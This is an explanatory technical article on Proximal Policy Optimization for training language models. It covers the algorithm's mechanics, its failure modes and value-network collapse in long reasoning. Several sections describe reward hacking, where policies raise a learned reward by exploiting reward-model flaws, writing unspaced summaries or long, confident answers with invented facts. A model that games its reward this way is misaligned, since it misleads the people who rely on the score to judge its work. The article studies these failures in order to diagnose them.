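# Proximal Policy Optimization for language models: how it fails, and whether other on-policy methods improve on it

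## How does PPO train a language model?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which means it improves a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train the language model GPT-2 on human judgments of its text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

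PPO also became known as hard to run. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) complained of its "complexity, instability, and sensitivity to hyperparameters" in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (hyperparameters are the settings an engineer picks before training). PPO trains two networks. Some later proposals repair or remove the second network, and others restrict the words the model may choose from. These proposals are hard to judge without knowing what the part they change does.

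### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 50,257 tokens in the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far, including the prompt, is the state $s_t$, and the next token is the action $a_t$. The model is the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which gives each possible next token a probability, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A response sampled from the policy during training is a rollout, and $T$ is its length in tokens.

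Text is a much simpler environment than a robot's surroundings, because appending $a_t$ to $s_t$ always gives $s_{t+1}$. The difficulty is the reward, which usually comes only once, after the last token. A 300-token answer involves 300 decisions but receives one reward, which doesn't show which decisions were good. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and a good part of PPO's machinery exists to deal with it. One can also treat the whole response as a single action. Ouyang and colleagues described their task this way, with the model receiving a prompt and producing a response, and the episode ending with a reward. In practice, PPO combines the two views, since it scores the response as a whole and updates the policy token by token.

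The reward can come from people or from a check. In the first case, labelers compare responses and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. For InstructGPT the labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model, a language model with a single number as its output, learned scores $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ such that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

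where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The result is an estimate of something noisy to begin with. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models fitted to some of the labelers predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy.

In the second case, a program computes what practitioners call a verifiable reward, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one and returning 1 or 0. PPO runs the same way with both kinds of reward, but the difference matters a lot when diagnosing failures. A policy can raise a learned score without writing better text, in which case the fault lies in the reward rather than the optimiser. An automatic check leaves less room for that, but it adds noise. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward estimates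 vary more when responses score exactly 0 or 1 than when their scores cluster closely.

### The plain policy gradient, and why it needs a baseline

Nobody can differentiate a labeler's opinion or an answer checker with respect to a model's weights. REINFORCE, the plain form of policy gradient, gets round this with an identity from calculus. For any probability $p$ that depends on $\theta$, $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, and this turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average that one can estimate from samples. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient comes out as

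$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the total reward of the sampled response and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses drawn from the policy. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely. REINFORCE moves the weights in that direction for every token it sampled, in proportion to the reward.

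This estimate is correct on average but very noisy in any one batch. For example, a model might choose once between two tokens, A and B, each with probability 0.5, where A earns a reward of 10 and B earns 8. One number $z$ controls the choice, and raising it makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B, so a sample of A gives an estimate of $+5$ and a sample of B gives $-4$. The true gradient is their mean, $+0.5$. Half of all samples give an estimate with the wrong sign, and every estimate is off by 4.5.

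If we subtract 9 from both rewards, a sample of A gives $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and a sample of B gives $(-1) \times (-0.5) = 0.5$. The mean is unchanged, but the noise is gone. The number subtracted is called a baseline. A baseline doesn't usually remove all the noise, but it never changes the mean as long as it doesn't depend on the token chosen, because the probabilities of all tokens sum to one and so their gradients sum to zero.

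The simplest baseline is the average reward of the batch. PPO uses a finer one, a second network that looks at each partial response and predicts the reward still to come. This is the value network, or critic, and its prediction is $V(s_t)$. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of the advantage,

$$A_t = Q_t - V(s_t).$$

Here $Q_t$ stands for the reward to be expected after choosing token $a_t$, and $V(s_t)$ for the reward to be expected before choosing. A positive advantage means that the token turned out better than the policy's usual choice at that point. (Methods such as RLOO and GRPO go back to averages over sampled responses and do without the second network.)

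### One iteration, in order

PPO trains a language model in repeated iterations. In InstructGPT, each iteration began with 512 prompts from a pool of about 31,000, and the current policy generated a response to each. The full run covered 256,000 responses over 500 iterations. For every token in a response, the software stores the probability that the policy assigned to it, because the update needs it later.

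Scoring comes next. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and returns one number, $r(x,y)$.

From this the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, computes its own probability for every token that the policy chose. The penalised reward for token $t$ is then

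$$r_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the weights that produced the rollout and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the InstructGPT value $\beta = 0.02$, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.20 and the reference model 0.10 costs $0.02 \times \log 2$, about 0.014. A token that has become half as likely as before earns the same amount back. Averaged over what the policy writes, the penalty can only be zero or a cost.

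Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a few stock responses and to keep its text close to the kind the reward model was trained on. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, since labelers judged style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. The right strength depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta = 0.05$ by default but lowered it to 0.0325 for 70-billion-parameter reward models, because a weaker penalty helped with those but not with smaller ones. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to hold a target distance. Most recent implementations keep $\beta$ fixed, and according to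 Lambert, many projects that train on verifiable rewards omit the penalty.

Next, the value network makes a prediction $V(s_t)$ at every position in every response. It is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues initialized it with the reward model's weights so that its early predictions would be close to actual scores.

With rewards and predictions in hand, the algorithm computes advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out the method that PPO normally uses. Its building block is the temporal-difference residual,

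$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which language-model training usually sets to 1 (no discount), and $V$ counts as zero once the response has ended. The residual is the surprise in one step: the reward just received, plus the change in the forecast. The advantage estimate adds up the residuals from the current token to the end, with weights that shrink:

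$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $l$ counts the steps ahead, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate looks.

A three-token answer shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose the answer earns a reward of 1, the KL penalty is zero, and the value network predicted 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.4 before the third. The residuals are $+0.2$, $-0.3$ and $+0.6$. With $\lambda = 0$, the second token has an advantage of $-0.3$ because the prediction fell after it, so PPO will make it less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, its advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction, $1 - 0.7 = +0.3$, so PPO will make it more likely. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, its advantage is $-0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = +0.27$.

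The same token in the same response can therefore become more or less likely, depending on how much weight $\lambda$ gives the value network's forecasts. A low $\lambda$ keeps out noise from later in the response, so it is the better choice when the forecasts are accurate, but it builds any errors in them into the update. At $\lambda = 1$ (with no discount), the estimate is noisy but correct on average, however bad the network is. Schulman et al. (2015) considered bias worse than noise because more samples will average out noise, while a biased estimate can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

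Many implementations then rescale the advantages to have mean zero and unit variance across the batch, so that a batch of unusually high or low rewards does not produce an outsized step. After that the algorithm updates both networks. It splits the batch into minibatches, and for each one it moves the policy to increase the clipped objective described below and moves the value network to reduce the squared error

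$$\big(V(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2, \qquad \hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t),$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction made at sampling time and the target $\hat{G}_t$ is that prediction corrected by what the rollout revealed. Once the passes over the batch are complete, the algorithm throws the batch away, and the updated policy writes the next one.

### The clipped objective, one token at a time

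After the first minibatch the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for the gap with the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})},$$

where $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to token $a_t$.

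Simply maximising $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ invites trouble, since a single lucky token could go on pulling its own probability upwards for as long as the batch lasts. The algorithm maximises this instead:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the sampled tokens. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. Usually $\epsilon$ is 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

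Suppose a token had probability 0.20 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is $+1$, the objective grows as the probability rises to 0.24, where the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is $-1$, the objective grows as the probability falls to 0.16, where the ratio is 0.8, and is flat below that.

| New probability | Ratio | Objective if advantage is +1 | Objective if advantage is −1 |
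|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5, pushes up | −0.8, flat |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.8, pushes up | −0.8, edge of the range |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0, pushes up | −1.0, pushes down |
| 0.24 | 1.2 | 1.2, edge of the range | −1.2, pushes down |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.2, flat | −1.5, pushes down |

The corners are asymmetric because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. Suppose a good token's probability has dropped to 0.10, perhaps because of updates for other tokens. Its ratio is outside the clipping range, but the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient remains and raises the probability again. The clip removes a token's gradient only when it would move the probability further in the direction it has already moved. It doesn't prevent that movement, though, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for the rest of the batch can still move this token past 0.24.

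Early experiments gave strong evidence that some such limit matters, though only for simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven control tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The latter is negative because the unclipped version ended up far worse than random on one task. A tighter clip ($\epsilon = 0.1$) scored 0.76 and a looser one ($\epsilon = 0.3$) scored 0.70, while the best variant that penalised the distance between the old and new policies scored 0.74. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes a practical advantage of clipping, which is that it approximates a trust region, a zone around the old policy within which an update is safe, without the second-order calculations required by PPO's predecessor, TRPO.

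People often use clipping and the KL penalty together. Clipping restrains how fast the policy changes by comparing it with itself a few steps earlier, and the point of comparison moves with each new batch. A token whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.24 in one iteration can therefore rise to 0.288 in the next, and at that rate it would be close to certain after nine iterations. The KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves in total, because it always compares the policy with the fixed model from which training began.

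### In what sense PPO is on-policy

An on-policy method learns from responses sampled by the current policy or a very recent copy of it. Off-policy methods such as Deep Q-Networks keep learning from stored, older experience. PPO collects fresh data at every iteration, so *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) and most other accounts classify it as on-policy. But within an iteration it takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and only the first is strictly on-policy. At that step every probability ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and PPO coincides with the plain policy gradient, with advantages in place of rewards.

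How stale the data gets depends on the settings. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and went through them once, so the policy had already been updated seven times when it reached the last minibatch. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps on each full batch. Responses are reused because generating them takes a lot of compute. In *Lecture 4* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives two to six passes as the usual range and warns that beyond about six, the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the data.

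### Four networks in memory

A PPO run on human preferences keeps four language models in memory. Training updates the policy and the value network, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. At seven billion parameters and 16 bits per parameter, each model takes about 14 gigabytes, so Lambert puts the total at 56 gigabytes for the weights alone, not counting the optimiser's state. The four models need not be the same size. InstructGPT's training used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value network with policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training 175-billion-parameter reward models was unstable, which made them a worse starting point for the value network.

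PPO doesn't need a reward model if an automatic check scores the responses, and it doesn't need a reference model if the KL penalty is dropped. That leaves the policy and the value network, which partly explains why so much later work is about whether the value network is worth keeping.

### Why PPO was the choice for preference training

By 2022 PPO was the best-understood algorithm in the field, and the InstructGPT results were the case for using it on language. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT also beat a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on human demonstrations about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what reinforcement learning added. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare PPO with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, so their result is good evidence for training on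 preferences but much weaker evidence for PPO in particular.

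## What goes wrong in PPO runs, and which failures are PPO's own?

In some PPO runs, the reward climbs smoothly for thousands of steps while the text gets worse. In others, the reward drops within a few iterations and the model starts refusing questions or stopping mid-sentence. Engineers call both failures "collapse", which makes it hard to say how far PPO is to blame. PPO is meant to raise the reward, and it fails to do that only in the second kind of run.

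### What an operator sees

The easiest failure to miss is reward rising while quality falls. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Two runs earned unusually high rewards, but the policy ended up writing summaries without spaces, which began like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". In a less extreme version, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse, the policy repeats a stock pattern whatever the prompt. Its responses become less varied and usually longer.

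Other runs fail suddenly. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, describe models that began to refuse prompts or reply in incomplete sentences. The average response gets shorter and the reward falls.

Models can also deteriorate gradually. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, saw this after the reward had stopped growing.

Finally, some failures come from numerical errors and implementation bugs. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, report importance ratios above a million, compared with a usual upper clipping limit of 1.2. They also describe runs that sampled responses and computed losses as usual while the policy's weights never changed.

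### When the reward rises and the text gets worse

Zheng and colleagues gave a detailed early account of the first kind of failure. They fine-tuned their seven-billion-parameter policy on a million instructions, starting from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained further on Chinese text. They trained the reward model on comparisons labelled by professional annotators. For PPO, they used 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts, sampled 128 responses at a time and updated on minibatches of 32.

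With plain PPO, the training losses converged and the reward rose, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find a matching improvement when they compared the responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Judged by reward and loss alone, the run would have looked healthy.

The researchers then compared good runs with bad ones and settled on three measures that did reveal the collapse. The KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, and response length also rose. The third measure was perplexity, which is how uncertain the policy is about its own text. A perplexity of 10 means that the policy is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In collapsed runs perplexity fell, because the policy had become very sure of a few patterns. The distribution of rewards kept the same shape during the stable period, then grew a long tail after the collapse.

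The growth in length may come from the reward model. Zheng and colleagues found that, in the Chinese test pairs where the reward model disagreed most with people, the response it scored higher was notably longer and often contained invented facts. A policy that learns to write long, confident answers is therefore learning to produce what this reward model scores highly. All the PPO variants they tried also showed the same early changes in length and perplexity, which they took as a possible sign of bias in the reward model. It looks as if the reward determined how the policy drifted, and the details of the algorithm mostly affected how fast.

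A reward model's accuracy on test pairs doesn't predict this. After 200 training steps, their reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but starting PPO from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results.

### PPO-max, part by part

The same study built a modified PPO called PPO-max, choosing each part by comparing training runs with and without it, or with different settings.

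| Part of PPO-max | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|
| Normalise rewards with their running mean and variance, then clip them | Steadier than plain PPO. With a clip at 0.3 the warning signs still crept upwards. Looser clips gave higher rewards later on, but not better text |
| KL penalty on every token | Long stable runs. In a test of several weights, a weaker penalty gave more reward and more drift |
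| Start the value network from the reward model and train it alone first | The starting point made little difference to the final result; training the network beforehand steadied the run |
| Limit the size of the whole gradient | No clear difference between settings |
| Learn only from recent responses | Treating the starting model as the sampling policy, as if the store of old responses were endless, caused fluctuations only late in training |
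| Add a loss on ordinary pretraining text | Reduced the fall in scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions |
| Clip the value network's loss | Worked with rewards scaled by their standard deviation, but conflicted with changes to the advantages |

They rejected some other candidates. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, without subtracting the mean or clipping, made no visible difference. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain, could stabilise a run, but the experiments failed when one threshold was changed by 10%. Clipping the advantages had about the same effect as clipping the rewards but was harder to tune.

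Changing PPO's clipping range for the importance ratio also had little effect on the results, and no range stabilized training as the KL penalty did. In the original PPO experiments on simulated robots, by contrast, removing the clip severely hurt performance. The difference is possibly because clipping limits only each single update, while the policy here drifted steadily in a bad direction over many updates.

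PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human raters preferred the trained model 62% of the time and the model before PPO 5% of the time, and the rest were ties. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. The full method therefore worked, but the evidence for its separate parts is weaker. The researchers stopped the comparison runs once they had seen enough, and judged them largely by the training curves. They also warned against mixing several kinds of rescaling and clipping, and named two combinations that converged. PPO-max, which normalises rewards and clips the value loss, uses neither. The KL penalty, which mattered most, keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can still score sensibly, but doesn't make PPO a better optimiser.

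Kutalev and Markoff later tried normalising rewards by a moving average and standard deviation, as Zheng and colleagues had proposed, when training a Russian company's models of 7 and 29 billion parameters. They found that training "often diverged suddenly". Normalising the advantages within each batch instead kept runs stable for much longer.

That fix has a drawback, though, which explains the slow decay. Suppose the advantages in a batch spread over about one point early in training, and over 0.01 points later, when the policy has learned what it can and only noise is left. Dividing by the spread scales both batches to the same size, so the steps stay as large as before while their direction becomes random, and the model gradually gets worse. Kutalev and Markoff stopped early or lowered the learning rate, using scores on standard benchmarks such as GSM8K (school mathematics) to decide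 when. This failure would happen even with a perfect reward.

Huang and colleagues tested another related technique, which engineers use for numerical stability. They divided each batch of rewards by its standard deviation without subtracting the mean. This made the summaries shorter, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them less often.

### When the reward itself falls

Lin and colleagues ran into the sudden kind of collapse while training OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless. They had taken the usual precautions of first fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses and using a KL penalty, but runs still failed. Responses became shorter, random samples contained unfinished sentences, and reward dropped suddenly.

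They searched for settings that would keep training stable. A learning rate of 1e-6 and two passes over each batch worked best. Batches of 128 and 2,048 responses both led to unstable training, so they settled on 512. They don't explain why both sizes failed. Small batches give noisier estimates. Large ones may make the data stale. If the minibatch size stayed at the 32 they list for their final settings, two passes over 2,048 responses would mean 128 updates on data generated before the first update, compared with 32 for a batch of 512. Batches of 128 responses don't always fail, since PPO-max ran for its 10,000 steps with batches of that size.

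In their most informative result, Lin and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. In theory, a weaker penalty allows a higher reward because the policy has more freedom. This held for values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.3. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the highest possible reward, and it ended up worse than with 0.05. The pattern appeared across more than 20 independent runs. PPO therefore failed to reach a policy that was available and had a higher reward.

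The value network's loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same moment. Raising the network's learning rate, lowering it, or changing it every ten batches made no significant difference. It did help to restart from the model three iterations before the failure, with a fresh value network that trained alone for one iteration. The restarted run usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations, but by then it had reached a much higher reward.

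The jump in the value network's loss could be a cause or a result of the policy's broken output. A value network that goes wrong produces bad advantages for training the policy. But the loss also jumps when the policy suddenly starts writing broken sentences, because the network's old predictions become wrong. The successful restarts fit somewhat better with the value network failing first, but they also rewound the policy, so they can't separate the two effects.

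Lin and colleagues also trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. LoRA runs sometimes reached a better reward than full training. The researchers attributed this to stability, because full training could collapse before reaching the same reward.

### Faults in the code and the arithmetic

Some failures blamed on PPO come from the software around it. Huang and colleagues rebuilt an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 details that programmers have to get right in the code. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds.

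One of these details is dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Before the first update, the importance ratio should be exactly 1 for every token. With dropout on, the same weights give the same token a different probability each time, so the ratio is wrong before anything has changed, and so is the KL penalty. Switching dropout off removes the problem. (Recent systems can bring it back in another form when the software that samples responses and the software that computes gradients disagree slightly about the same token.)

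Responses can also grow too long because of how training examples are padded. Training data uses a special token to mark the end of a text and often a second one to pad short examples to a common length. Many programmers use one token for both. The training code ignores padding, so it then ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. An operator who sees responses running to the length limit may suspect PPO, but the problem arose in the supervised training before it.

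The end marker also affects the reward. A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training makes only the number at the end marker meaningful. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the numbers along the response ran from about −7 to 0.24, and the valid score at the end was 0.65. If a response is cut off before its end marker, the code may train the policy on one of the meaningless numbers. Giving every unfinished response a fixed score of −1 prevents this and also teaches the policy to finish in time.

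With such details settled, the project needed only one learning rate for all three training stages and all three model sizes, and did not search over settings. GPT-3.5 judged the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries better than the human-written references nearly 80% of the time. These results are fair evidence that part of PPO's reputation for sensitivity comes from its implementations. However, the task was fairly easy, since the summaries were at most 53 tokens long.

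Haque and colleagues found similar problems in much smaller models, with 70 to 410 million parameters. They ran PPO for 250 steps on each of fifteen combinations of five models and three text collections. Some policies stayed frozen because certain versions of the software that combines LoRA with PPO wrongly marked the added matrices as not trainable. Merging the existing LoRA matrices into the model and attaching new ones fixed this.

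They traced the enormous ratios, which appeared in models under 200 million parameters, to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing few digits. The code computes the ratio as

$$\rho_t = \exp\big(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}\big),$$

so a rounding error in either logarithm becomes a percentage error in the ratio. Between −8 and −16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/16 apart. Rounding two log-probabilities in that range can therefore shift their difference by up to 1/16 and the ratio by about 6%, nearly a third of the distance from 1 to the edge of the clipping range. That is harmful enough, but a ratio of a million requires the logarithms to differ by 13.8. Rounding at this last step can't produce such a gap alone, so errors deeper in the network or an already damaged policy must have added to it. Haque and colleagues also divide by the starting model's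 probability rather than that of the policy that sampled the response, so their ratio includes all the drift since training began.

They ran the whole PPO stage in 32-bit precision, limited extreme rewards, skipped any minibatch with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers. All fifteen runs then finished, but only three showed a statistically significant gain in reward, and one got significantly worse. They tested the measures separately only on the 70-million-parameter model and one collection. That test doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because the version that diverged in its first minibatch also lacked a reference model.

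### Failures that any strong optimiser would share

A failure in a PPO run comes from the reward if it would still occur with a perfect optimiser, one that always found the best policy for the objective it was given. Otherwise, it comes from PPO or its code.

For a reward with a KL penalty, the best policy is known exactly. Lin and colleagues give the formula, which in the notation used for PPO's reward is

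$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Now let there be a nonsensical response that the reward model scores one point above a good one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor in its favour is $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Even if the starting model writes the nonsense a million times less often than the good answer, the ideal policy writes it 485 times more often. The penalty slows the slide into a flaw of this size, but it can't make the flaw unprofitable.

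The unreadable summaries that Huang and colleagues reported fit this description. They came from two runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, in which the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached 50 and 85. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. Both runs still earned higher rewards after this deduction, and Huang and colleagues remark that nothing was wrong with them from an optimisation point of view. GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time.

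The 1-billion-parameter reward models were also the weakest. On pairs of summaries that people had compared, they agreed with GPT-3.5 about 40% of the time on average, while the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed 73% and 77% of the time. The experiments scaled the policy and reward model together, so the larger models' better results can't be attributed to the reward model alone. But the same algorithm with the same settings did well with the larger models and produced unspaced text with the smallest.

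Rejection sampling can fail in the same way, even though it has no value network, importance ratio or clipping. The engineer samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on the selected responses and repeats. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a glitch that always earns the top score. With 32 samples per prompt, the number Lin and colleagues used, a response with the glitch is selected for about 3% of prompts in the first round. If the fine-tuned model produces the glitch as often as it appears in the training data, a response with the glitch is selected for about 64% of prompts in the second round and for practically all of them in the third.

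Lin and colleagues observed related damage when they trained OpenLLaMA-3B with rejection sampling. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. It was forgetting skills the reward didn't cover, rather than exploiting a flaw in the reward. So a model can lose ability as its reward rises even when it isn't trained with PPO.

Kutalev and Markoff found similar evidence. They trained their reward model on responses written by other language models. On their own model's summaries, it agreed with people 72% of the time when the longer summary was better, but only 34% when the shorter one was. PPO with this reward made the model better at some types of task and worse at others, and early in training, response length rose with the reward. They then tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model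 or a value network. With a similar collection of other models' responses, the DPO-trained model won 57% of comparisons with the original model, but some tasks again got worse. With about 11,000 comparisons between the model's own responses, it won 64% and no type of task got worse. Better data therefore fixed a problem that remained after the change of algorithm, although the comparison isn't clean because the number of training passes changed too.

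### A test that tells the two apart

The practical test is to save checkpoints during the run, have each one answer the same unseen prompts, and score the answers with a judge that had no part in training. The judge can be a panel of people, a reward model trained on different comparisons, or a program that checks answers. The test compares how the judge's score and the training reward change across checkpoints.

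| Reward used in training | Independent score | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The reward: the policy is exploiting a flaw in it |
| Falls | Falls | PPO's settings, the value network, numerical precision |
| Flat from the start | Flat | Frozen weights, or a reward that barely separates good responses from bad |

By this test, the unspaced summaries are a failure of the reward. The collapse that Lin and colleagues saw at low $\beta$ very probably belongs in the second row. They didn't need a second judge to establish that, because the training reward ended below what a run with a stronger penalty had achieved. That can't happen at the true optimum, because loosening the penalty never lowers the best policy's reward. Comparing runs with different penalties is therefore an easy extra check for optimiser failure.

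Variation between random seeds is a poor guide to whether PPO itself is unstable. Two of the four seeds for Huang's smallest model went badly wrong, but Huang and colleagues had also trained the reward models with four seeds. Some of those reward models may by chance have been easier to exploit, and the results don't show how much of the difference between seeds came from PPO.

A judge isn't independent if it shares the reward model's biases. If both favour long answers, both scores will rise while the policy learns to pad, so it helps to compare answers of similar length. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts came close to those of human raters, with more ties, which supports using a strong model when people are too expensive. Simple automatic measures are much weaker. In one of the three significant successes that Haque and colleagues report, for a 360-million-parameter model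 trained on Wikipedia text, reward rose by 0.27 while word overlap with the reference texts fell by about a third. The overlap score can't show whether the policy was exploiting its reward model, which had learned from artificially damaged text, or writing more varied text, which naturally overlaps less with any one reference.

Some runs will fail for both reasons, one after the other. Zheng and colleagues found that over-optimised responses had moved outside the range of text on which the reward model was trained. Scores for such text can be erratic and therefore hard for a value network to predict, so a run that begins by exploiting its reward can end with the optimiser breaking down. Scoring several checkpoints, not only the last, shows which failure came first.

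Failures are easier to diagnose when rewards come from a reliable answer checker, because the policy has little to exploit. If PPO collapses under such a reward, PPO itself is much more likely to be the cause.

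## Why does PPO's value network destabilise training?

Several groups saw PPO collapse even with a reliable answer checker in 2025 and 2026, when they trained models to solve problems through long written reasoning, and they traced the collapse to the value network. Lin and colleagues' results did not show whether the value network or the policy fails first. The later experiments are more informative because they change how the value network learns, keep most other things fixed, and check whether the collapse goes away.

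If an answer checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value network should predict the probability that the current policy will reach a correct answer from a given partial response. Researchers can estimate this probability by having the policy finish the same partial response a few hundred times and calculating the fraction of answers that are correct.

### Starting from the wrong network

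In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that responses became much shorter and accuracy fell soon after training began. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with no KL penalty. Following common practice in preference training, they started the value network from a reward model and set $\lambda$ to 0.95.

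The checker scored only the final answer, so the reward itself didn't favour short reasoning. When the researchers plotted advantages against position in the response, they found that earlier tokens had systematically higher advantages. They attribute this to the reward model, which learned to score complete responses at the end marker and tends to give lower scores to less complete text. When it is used as a value network, its predictions therefore rise as the response goes on, even if the chance of success hasn't changed. Each rise counts as a positive prediction error, and a token's advantage adds up the errors that follow it, so earlier tokens get higher advantages.

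For example, suppose the prediction rises by 0.001 per token without justification. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token with 100 more tokens after it gets a false advantage of about 0.02, a token with ten after it gets 0.008, and the last few get almost none. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the larger false advantages on early tokens make the policy write shorter responses. They don't derive this effect on length, but their fix supports it.

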